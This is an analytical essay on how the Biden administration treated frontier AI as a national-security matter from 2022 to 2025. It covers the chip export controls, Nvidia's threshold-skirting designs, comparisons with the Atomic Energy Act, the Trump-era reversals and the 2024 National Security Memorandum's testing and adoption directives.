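# The Biden administration's national-security framing of frontier AI, 2022–2025

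## Background: computing power, export law and two ways to govern a technology

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the administration of US President Joe Biden issued a series of rules and directives on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials, above all National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, justified them on national-security grounds. US national-security controls vary widely and cover both plutonium and some machine tools. The question is how far the Biden measures treated frontier AI as a strategic asset akin to a weapon, and how far as a commercial technology that some foreign buyers should not have.

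Four of the five main measures are trade rules issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the dates of these rules.

- October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
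- October 2023: BIS tightens those limits, after the chip designer Nvidia had built chips for China that fell just below them.
- 24 October 2024: Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25, on AI and national security (the Memorandum).
- December 2024: BIS extends the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS issues the Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and for some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

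### Why chips became the lever

All four trade rules mainly restrict compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and only the last also covers the models themselves. The rules focus on compute because training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. An algorithm runs over a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. No single chip could do this in a useful time, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips in data centres.

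In the summer of 2020, Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that policymakers talked endlessly about data, which they liked to compare to oil, and took compute for granted. His *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Majalla reprinted as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, starts from data, algorithms and compute as the three inputs to AI. He had set out the same scheme at more length in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. China did well on data and had made notable progress on algorithms, but it lagged in compute.

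To show the importance of compute, he cited OpenAI's estimate that the amount used in the top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. He also noted that training GPT-3, OpenAI's newly released text generator, took the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a full day, or about 3 × 10²³ calculations in total.

The supply of such chips also depended on companies in a few countries. American firms dominated chip design software, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. A new factory cost more than $20 billion, and some of its machines cost more than $100 million each. China had been trying to catch up since 1977, and in 2014 it set up a state fund, aiming to meet 80 percent of its own demand by 2030. In 2020 it still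 imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China, so Chinese companies supplied roughly 8 percent.

The supply chain for the most advanced AI chips is even narrower. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip rules in the Biden White House, calls chipmaking equipment the foundation of the whole strategy. Five companies make the vast majority of the advanced equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam.

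Buchanan proposed export controls on chips or on the equipment used to make them, but he was less sure of these controls than the essay's title suggests. He wrote that they might bring diminishing returns, because shutting out Western competitors could help China build its own industry in the long run. He therefore thought equipment was the more promising target, because it was what China was least likely to develop alone, and he thought time to act was running out.

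Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, gave much the same reasoning at Brookings' *Global China* event (2022), days before BIS issued the first chip rule. He said it made no sense to restrict a technology that others could replicate overnight, or one that a firm in another country would sell instead. On that view, an export control makes sense only if the product is hard to copy and allies also refuse to sell it. Chipmaking equipment was hard to copy, but getting allies to refuse sales required diplomacy with Japan and the Netherlands.

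### The group that arrived in 2021

Buchanan joined the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he says he was part of a small group who came in with the same conviction about compute, along with Chhabra, McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. Some of them already knew one another. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on a Wired report, traces the export controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Chhabra and Buchanan.

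Their belief was a forecast, and Buchanan concedes that nobody could prove it at the time. The strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded the AI company Anthropic. They had found that a language model's prediction error falls by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-3 followed within months and fitted the pattern. Nobody could tell from the trend whether it would continue, or how useful a lower prediction error would be to an army or an economy.

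McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that some colleagues were completely convinced the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". By his account, the group agreed that controls on chips would be worthwhile either way.

That last claim is too strong. If progress had stalled, American firms would still have lost sales in China, and Beijing would still have gained a reason to build its own equipment, a drawback Buchanan had identified in 2020. Buchanan gave ChinaTalk a better defence of the policy. He said the same chips are used for nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, so the case for controls did not depend on very powerful AI ever arriving. Both men are also looking back on a policy they helped to make, at a time when their forecast looked right. The 2020 essay is better evidence of foresight because Buchanan published it before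 he had a policy to defend.

Top officials were not yet making this argument in public by the summer of 2021. In a speech that July, preserved on the White House website, Sullivan said that America's rivals regarded big data as a strategic asset and urged the country to do the same. He also described chips as part of a "digital base layer" of hardware in which the United States had lost ground, and promised to work with allies on export controls. But he did not single out compute as the input that would decide who led in AI. His September 2022 speech brought the group's thinking into declared policy.

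Describing what the group thought they were restricting, McGuire lists logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous systems and an edge in cyber operations, along with the economic benefits of being in the lead. The technology he describes improves nearly every activity of a state, military or civilian, and is not much like a bomb. McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control before he turned to technology, considers AI the strategic technology of this century, as nuclear technology was of the last, but he denies that the two are alike.

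### How US export law reaches a foreign factory

Most of the legal instrument the group needed already existed. American export law for dual-use goods rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on BIS rules called the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first checks whether the regulations cover an item, then whether it appears on the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive goods, software and technology by technical specification. The exporter also checks where the item is going and who will receive it. Depending on the results, the exporter may ship without a licence or must apply for one, which BIS can grant or refuse. A separate Entity List names foreign companies and people whom BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sales to them need a licence even for many items that would otherwise not require one.

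Congress also let BIS make rules faster than most federal agencies, which must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from that requirement, so BIS can put a rule into force first and invite comments afterwards.

The regulations cover goods made in the United States wherever those goods are. Goods made abroad come under them by two routes, which BIS describes in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), the notice of its May 2020 rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The first route covers foreign products that contain more than a set percentage of controlled American parts or software. The second, the foreign direct product rule, applies based on how the product was made. A chip with no American components can fall under US law if its manufacturer used American technology or software, or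 used machines made with them.

The Huawei case showed what the second route could do. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from American suppliers but left it free to design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan. Under the May 2020 rule, a chip that Huawei designed was subject to US law, even if it was made abroad, when equipment essential to making it was itself a product of listed American technology. The foundry then needed an American licence to send the chip to Huawei. Every advanced foundry depended on such equipment, so hardly any could avoid the rule.

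At first the rule covered only chips that Huawei had produced or developed itself. In August 2020, according to the legal news service JD Supra, BIS widened it to stop Huawei from buying other companies' foreign-made chips instead.

Restricting companies by name has a weakness, though, because companies can change their names and owners. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese state-backed consortium. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

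The Biden group kept the legal device used in the Huawei rule but changed its target. According to McGuire, the Huawei rule denied one company all chips, whereas the later rules denied a whole country certain types of chip. He presents this as continuity with the first Trump administration. That is correct legally, but the policy was a larger step because a country-wide rule applies to universities, hospitals and online shops as well as the army.

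### The Atomic Energy Act as a yardstick

Nuclear energy is the obvious comparison for judging whether that step amounted to treating AI as a weapon. The United States clearly treated nuclear energy as one, and it too promised great civilian benefits. Congress acknowledged those benefits in the opening lines of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, then made every civilian purpose subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

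The Act took the field out of private hands almost entirely. It made a new federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the sole owner of all plants for producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), except for research facilities too small to supply a bomb. The Commission also owned the material and could distribute it to researchers and doctors, but no private person could own, export or import it. Industrial use of atomic energy required a licence, which the Commission could not issue until Congress had had ninety days to consider a report on that use.

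Congress created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. Ordinarily an official has to decide to classify a piece of information, but Restricted Data is "born classified", as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*. It is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Congress also forbade exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations, even Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb, until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

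Eight years later Congress loosened the system with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which allowed licensed private companies to own and run nuclear facilities and friendly countries to receive nuclear material under formal cooperation agreements. Congress kept the Restricted Data category, and the government continued to own the material until a revision in 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. A government can therefore let private industry into a field and still treat the technology largely as weapons material.

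Ordinary commercial products, such as office printers, are at the other extreme, and items subject to dual-use export controls fall in between. Five tests distinguish them.

| Test | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Dual-use control | Ordinary product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns and directs development? | A federal commission | Private firms | Private firms |
| What is secret? | Nearly all data in the field, from its creation | Firms' own secrets; sending controlled technology abroad may need a licence | Firms' own secrets |
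| Who may buy? | No one may own the material; the state distributes it at home | Anyone at home; abroad it depends on the item, country and buyer | Almost anyone |
| What may the state inspect or forbid at home? | Production, possession and use without permission; frequent inspections | Little that is unconnected with exports | Whatever general safety and consumer law covers |
| Do rivals negotiate limits? | Treaties take precedence over the Act; sharing waits on international safeguards | Suppliers may coordinate; the target country need not agree | No |

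Some of these tests distinguish a weapon from a dual-use good better than others. A refusal to sell to China is weak evidence by itself that Washington is treating a technology as a weapon, because it would refuse China a missile and might also refuse it a machine tool. Restrictions on allies, or on buyers inside the United States, would be much stronger evidence, since dual-use controls normally leave both fairly free to buy.

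The government funded the development of nuclear and space technology, whereas AI, as Buchanan told ChinaTalk, has come almost exclusively from the private sector. In 1946 Congress only had to keep nuclear technology that the Army already held. A president who wanted the government to own frontier AI in 2021 would have had to take it from shareholders, and might have been unwilling to do that no matter how dangerous he thought the technology was.

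## The administration's case: keep the most advanced chips from China

### From "a couple of generations" to the largest possible lead

In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rule, Sullivan announced a new aim for export controls. He said the United States had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

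A sliding scale lets a rival buy better products every few years, because older products can be exported once American firms have moved far enough beyond them. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the limit can stay fixed while American products improve, and the gap grows without any new rule.

Sullivan also said that the export controls Washington and its allies had put on Russia that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" to use against adversaries.

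Sullivan sounded more restrained at the Brookings Institution in April 2023. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. He rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade", saying that the controls covered only technology that could "tilt the military balance" and that trade between the two countries had just set a record.

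In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Bob Davis suggested to Sullivan that the two speeches did not fit together. Sullivan answered that the yard is small because it holds few products, while the large lead is how far behind the frontier China must stay in those products. He also gave a diplomatic reason: by keeping the yard small, Washington could show Beijing that it was choosing not to do more. He called China's retaliation, which restricted metals such as gallium and germanium, "quite manageable".

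His answer removes the contradiction, but he also told Davis that even in 2022 his team was convinced AI would transform "basically everything", and that compute was central to it. If so, the yard is small in the number of products it covers but very large in what those products can do.

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024) set out the questions the administration was using by October 2024 to decide which technologies to restrict. Officials asked whether a technology was or would become foundational to national security, where America was ahead or behind, whether competitors had substitutes, and how broad a coalition would support a control, but not how much of the technology's use was civilian.

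### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The official grounds for the controls were more narrowly military than those in Sullivan's first speech. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming. BIS believed that two supercomputers, built by China's National University of Defense Technology with American processors, were used for nuclear weapons work. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

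The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more. BIS would refuse these licences by default. The foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips made in Taiwan.

For chipmaking, BIS listed certain advanced machines. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction that an exporter knew was going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* gives the thresholds:

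- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less
- flash storage (NAND) with 128 layers or more

BIS presumed refusal for Chinese-owned factories and promised foreign-owned ones a case-by-case decision.

The limits on people come closest to treating chips as weapons material. American law already restricted how "US persons" could support nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or missiles, but generally only if they knew their work would contribute to one. BIS argued that China's merging of civilian and military industry had made this hard to know. It therefore used these weapons controls to require a licence for US persons who supported advanced chip production in China, even when they could not tell what the chips were for. An American engineer, for example, needed a licence to service a foreign-made machine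 in a Chinese memory factory.

In other respects the rule was much looser than the 1946 Atomic Energy Act was on plutonium. It did not limit who could buy the chips inside the United States. The new chip requirement also exempted "deemed exports", the release of technology to foreign nationals, so it did not by itself stop a Chinese engineer from working on these chips in California.

### The A100, the A800 and the H20

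Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, shows how the chip test worked. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, slightly above the threshold of 4,800. Its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold. The A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence.

Within weeks Nvidia had a replacement, the A800, which does arithmetic just as fast but whose links to other chips carry only 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal because the rule covered only chips that met both its arithmetic and link-speed thresholds. Slower links delay training when thousands of chips work on one model, because the chips constantly exchange partial results, but good engineers can work around much of the loss.

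In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and relied on the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance (TPP). A chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of its link speed, so the rule now covered the A800. BIS added a lower tier starting at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, partly to stop resale to China.

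Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about one percent below the threshold. Its performance per square millimetre is also just low enough to avoid the stricter test for dense chips.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 test? | Under the 2023 test? |
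|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than Nvidia's flagship H100. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, whereas running a trained model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving users, a difference that TPP did not measure.

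In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor, because Chinese designers such as Huawei needed it for their own products. The restriction did not cover memory already built into a processor like the H20. BIS also placed controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List.

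In Schneider's ChinaTalk interview *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan admitted that the link-speed criterion "didn't make sense" and said that his team was "learning as we went". But part of the problem would arise with any numerical limit on a commercial product, because Nvidia was entitled to build up to the limit and had good reason to do so.

### Can civilian and military use be separated?

Sullivan gave his fullest defence of the controls in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said China had caught up in several military fields, but "we didn't go hand them the jet engine and hypersonic missiles". He saw very high-end compute the same way, because frontier AI might be a "transformative national security technology" that a country keeps for itself.

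Unlike hypersonic missiles, however, jet engines have civilian buyers. American manufacturers have supplied them to Chinese airlines for decades, while the US government has refused to equip Chinese fighters. Selling the civilian version and withholding the military one is ordinary dual-use policy. If chips were like jet engines, the United States could sell them to Chinese hospitals and refuse them to the army.

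Sullivan thought this impossible because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. China's technology companies have deep ties to its military, he said, so a promise to use chips for only one purpose could not be enforced. The problem is worse because the same processor can run a weapons simulation one day and a medical model the next. He seems right on this point, since an inspector who can check where a chip is would still have great difficulty checking what it has computed.

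Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, objected that the purpose of the controls had changed over time. He said defenders first wanted to deny China cutting-edge military applications, then the ability to build frontier models at all, and by 2025 hoped that America could run ten times as many AI workers. That looked to him like a general denial of AI's economic benefits, and he asked whether an ordinary Chinese person would conclude that Washington was withholding their AI doctor.

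Sullivan said that was "absolutely not" the intention, and he did not believe it would be the effect either. He conceded that generative AI had changed his team's view of which technologies to restrict. He also included "coercive economic statecraft tools" among the advantages he wanted America to have, though he distinguished them from broad economic growth.

Sullivan's answer about intentions is credible, but his answer about effects is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If compute is the critical input and the controls make it scarce, Chinese hospitals and manufacturers will have less of it. They may well be hit harder than the army, which can claim the first share of the country's chips. The controls can still hurt the army indirectly by slowing the private companies whose models it would use, but then the policy works by damaging the civilian economy, which makes it broader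 than a restriction on military goods. That choice is defensible if frontier AI matters as much to security as he thinks.

### Has denial preserved a lead?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips that were designed to comply with the 2022 rule and that the administration banned a year later. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained its V3 base model on 2,048 H800s, which were H100s with slower links. The episode shows that the 2022 rule's test for which chips to restrict was badly drawn and corrected late. Many observers took the model as proof that the controls had failed, but it is little evidence of what DeepSeek could have done without those chips.

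DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Sullivan relies on statements like these, and they are better evidence than his other argument, that Beijing would not campaign against the controls unless they worked, because a government can also resent a policy that fails. Beijing also discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20 in the summer of 2025, after Washington had agreed to allow its sale, which suggests that getting more chips was not Beijing's only aim.

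Smuggling has weakened the controls, but nobody knows by how much. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a minor problem to the source of a large part of China's supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long played the problem down. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was his first such acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

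A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. The controls cover shipments of chips, and a developer in Beijing who rents time in a Malaysian data centre receives no chips. At the same hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

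Equipment may be the more serious gap, since Buchanan had considered it the best target in 2020. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out to Sullivan that sales of chipmaking machines to China had doubled and then doubled again. Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule to block sales by Dutch and Japanese firms, but it negotiated instead, and Chinese factories stockpiled machines during the talks. Sullivan told Schneider that China "obviously" got more equipment than it would have if Washington had coerced its allies. He still thinks coercion would have done more harm in the long run, but says he cannot prove it.

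The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The United States has therefore kept its lead throughout the controls, but it is hard to say how much of that lead they produced, because American companies also had more money and a head start, while Chinese developers could learn from published research and from the outputs of American models.

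Seven months is also a modest lead for a policy that aimed for the largest possible one. Sullivan prefers to judge the controls by compute, and he told The Wire China that the difference between the two sides on that measure is "night and day". He added that the story of how this turns into a lasting AI advantage "is yet to be fully written". That is a fair reading of the evidence, because the controls have made compute scarcer in China. The scarcity probably slows Chinese companies, especially in serving many users at once, but it has not kept them from building models close to the frontier.

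### The case for selling, and the reversals after Biden

The rival policy is to sell China good chips so that it keeps depending on American technology. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on research. But a ban guarantees Huawei a market. Buchanan himself raised a version of this worry in 2020.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* ties export policy to forecasts of AI progress. It argues that if no breakthrough is near, strict controls may fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The article assumed that AI progress had plateaued, but the rapid advances of 2026 have made that premise out of date. The commercial argument does not depend on the premise, but without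 it the case for accepting the security risk is much weaker.

Sullivan makes two replies to the dependence argument in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. He says China decided to end its dependence on American chips long before the controls, so sales will not change its mind and will only help its companies until they can do without Nvidia. He believes the same thing happened to Tesla in electric cars. He also says Nvidia hardly needed the Chinese market, since it was worth less than $400 billion when it objected to the 2022 rule and several trillion three years later. The first reply has a weakness, because a country that wants independence may still pursue it more slowly when good imports are available. But the dependence argument has a larger weakness, because Chinese cloud companies can use American chips to run Chinese models for customers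 around the world, who would then depend on China for their AI.

President Donald Trump's second administration moved between the two policies. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, closing the gap that Biden's rules had left. In July it reversed itself, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers hooked on American technology by selling them chips well below Nvidia's best. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes the controls in this period as leverage in trade talks. Sullivan told the magazine that they "should not be up for negotiation".

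In December 2025 Trump went much further and announced he would allow sales of the H200, with the government taking 25 percent. Unlike the H20, the H200 was not a weakened product made for the Chinese market, and its TPP is nearly seven times as high. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing called it Nvidia's second-best chip and said China did not plan to match it for two years. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

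Sullivan had expected the next administration to keep and refine the controls, partly because Trump's first administration had pioneered the approach by blocking sales of ASML's most advanced machines. He told The Wire China that the reversal came as "somewhat of a surprise". He had built the policy on BIS rules, which a president can change without Congress. Biden's officials had wanted to withhold the chip at almost any price, but Trump's allowed its sale in return for a percentage of the revenue.

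A year after the H200 announcement, senators of both parties were attacking sales to China. At the December 2026 hearing, Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang made only the general dependence argument, that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. He did not ask the senators to let Nvidia sell more to China.

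## The case that policy stopped short of treating AI as a weapon: the 2024 National Security Memorandum

The chip controls restricted foreign buyers. At home, the Biden administration let private companies build, own and sell frontier AI, and developers needed no licence to train or release a model. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private ownership of plutonium. The administration was treating domestic AI as a commercial technology and regulating it fairly lightly.

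### Reports on very large training runs

Biden came closest to regulating developers in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The White House invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3 took. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

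Companies had to report how they protected the training run and the finished weights, and who held those weights. They also had to hand over the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. But once a company had filed its report, it could continue training and release the model regardless of the test results.

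In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirements, which its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes as mandatory. Developers would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final.

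The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticised Biden for basing these requirements on a "Cold War–era law". Although the choice of law looks military, Biden used it only to collect information. He did not use the power it gives presidents to make companies fill defence orders ahead of their other customers' orders.

### Sullivan's three contrasts with earlier technologies

Sullivan explained the administration's approach when he announced the Memorandum at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024. He told an audience of military and intelligence professionals that AI differed from earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons and space flight, because it was advancing faster, its course was less certain and private companies were leading its development.

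He illustrated the speed with proteins. By 2018 scientists had determined the structures of about 150,000 of them, sometimes after years of laboratory work on a single one. Four years later Google DeepMind had published predicted structures for hundreds of millions. On the uncertainty, he said some of the experts he consulted expected AI to keep improving exponentially within the decade, while others thought it had plateaued or soon would. He said policy had to be ready for everything in between.

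Sullivan said that public money had produced many of the great technologies of the past 80 years, but that companies had driven most of the last decade's progress in AI. He was glad that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training. Buchanan contrasted AI with nuclear weapons and space in the same way. He told ChinaTalk that AI needed a "Rickover" to work the companies' products into military operations, referring to the admiral who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

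Speed and uncertainty are better reasons than private funding for leaving frontier AI unlicensed. Private funding explains why the government did not own the technology, but private companies also design missiles, and the government decides who may buy them. A law like the 1946 Act has to define what it controls, and in 2024 nobody could say with confidence which models would turn out to be dangerous.

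### Immigration, power and government adoption

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to build international rules for AI. Nearly all its orders are addressed to government departments.

Much of the work under the first objective would help private industry. Biden made the entry of foreigners with AI skills a national-security priority and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to attract them. Officials also had 90 days to start looking for ways to speed up visas for people working in sensitive fields, including by narrowing the criteria that trigger extra security checks. Many of these recruits would go to private companies, whereas the foreign scientists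 the Manhattan Project relied on worked in secret government laboratories.

Biden's chief of staff was to coordinate faster permits for data centres and for the power plants, transmission lines and fibre that serve them. Sullivan said the country risked falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years. (A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt.) The National Science Foundation was to give access to computing power to universities, non-profits and independent researchers, possibly including trusted collaborators abroad.

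The Memorandum also dealt with espionage. Foreign competitors had used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to obtain American science, and the White House expected them to do the same with AI. Intelligence officials had 90 days to recommend better ways of identifying these threats and 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. Sullivan promised to help developers with timely warnings about spies and hackers, but the companies remained responsible for their own security, and the published text set no standard they had to meet.

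The second objective was faster adoption of AI by the government. Sullivan warned that America might have the best models and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 210 days to propose purchasing rules that would let AI companies compete even if they had little experience with government contracts.

Buchanan compared this to the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used to far greater effect in the Second. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power only gives the country time, and that if the country wastes it, "we get zero points". This part of the Memorandum is clearly about military power, but it describes the government as a customer, buying models from companies that also sell them to the public.

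### Voluntary tests and classified ones

The AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, was to lead testing of frontier models. It had 180 days to test at least two of them before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, cause harm on its own, or automate the development of other models with these capabilities.

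If the Institute found a serious danger, it would tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it could not stop the release. The Institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results.

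On a White House press call the evening before the announcement, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. A senior official said the administration was still working with Congress on regulation, and that the Memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration had 120 days to develop a way to quickly test whether a model could add to nuclear or radiological dangers. It would then complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model, testing the model as received and, where appropriate, after further training that might reveal hidden abilities. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of whether models could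 speed up cyberattacks.

### Where the Memorandum resembles weapons policy

The nuclear tests could use Restricted Data, the "born classified" atomic secrets of the 1946 Act, because only someone who knows the secret can tell whether a model has got it right. The Energy Department also had to report to the president every year and recommend any corrective action it thought necessary, including steps to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data.

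A model trained only on public physics papers could in principle combine them into a workable piece of bomb design, and a private company would then be selling access to a system that produces nuclear secrets. Weapons law would bear directly on a commercial model in that case, but only the bomb design would be protected. The law does not make the model's weights or the research behind it secret because the model contains some knowledge of physics.

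The Memorandum's language on "critical technical artifacts" comes closer to treating AI itself as sensitive. The White House defined these as information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's capabilities. Weights qualify, as do training data and code in some cases. Governments guard weapon designs for much the same reason. But the accompanying order was modest. It directed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, to consider whether a deal would give a foreigner access to such material. The Memorandum did not stop a company from publishing its weights for anyone to download, as Meta was already doing.

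The classified annex is harder to assess. A senior official said on the White House call that it "primarily addresses adversary threats", but the public cannot check this. The annex may well contain intelligence or military measures that would make the policy look more warlike. It is unlikely to contain a general licensing system for American developers, because they could hardly comply with rules they had never seen.

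### Limits on the government, and talks with Beijing

A companion framework, published with the Memorandum, set out what national-security agencies could not do with AI. On the call, the official said that agencies could not, for example, use AI with the aim of unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A separate class of "high-impact" uses required testing, human oversight and monitoring, although agencies could waive these requirements.

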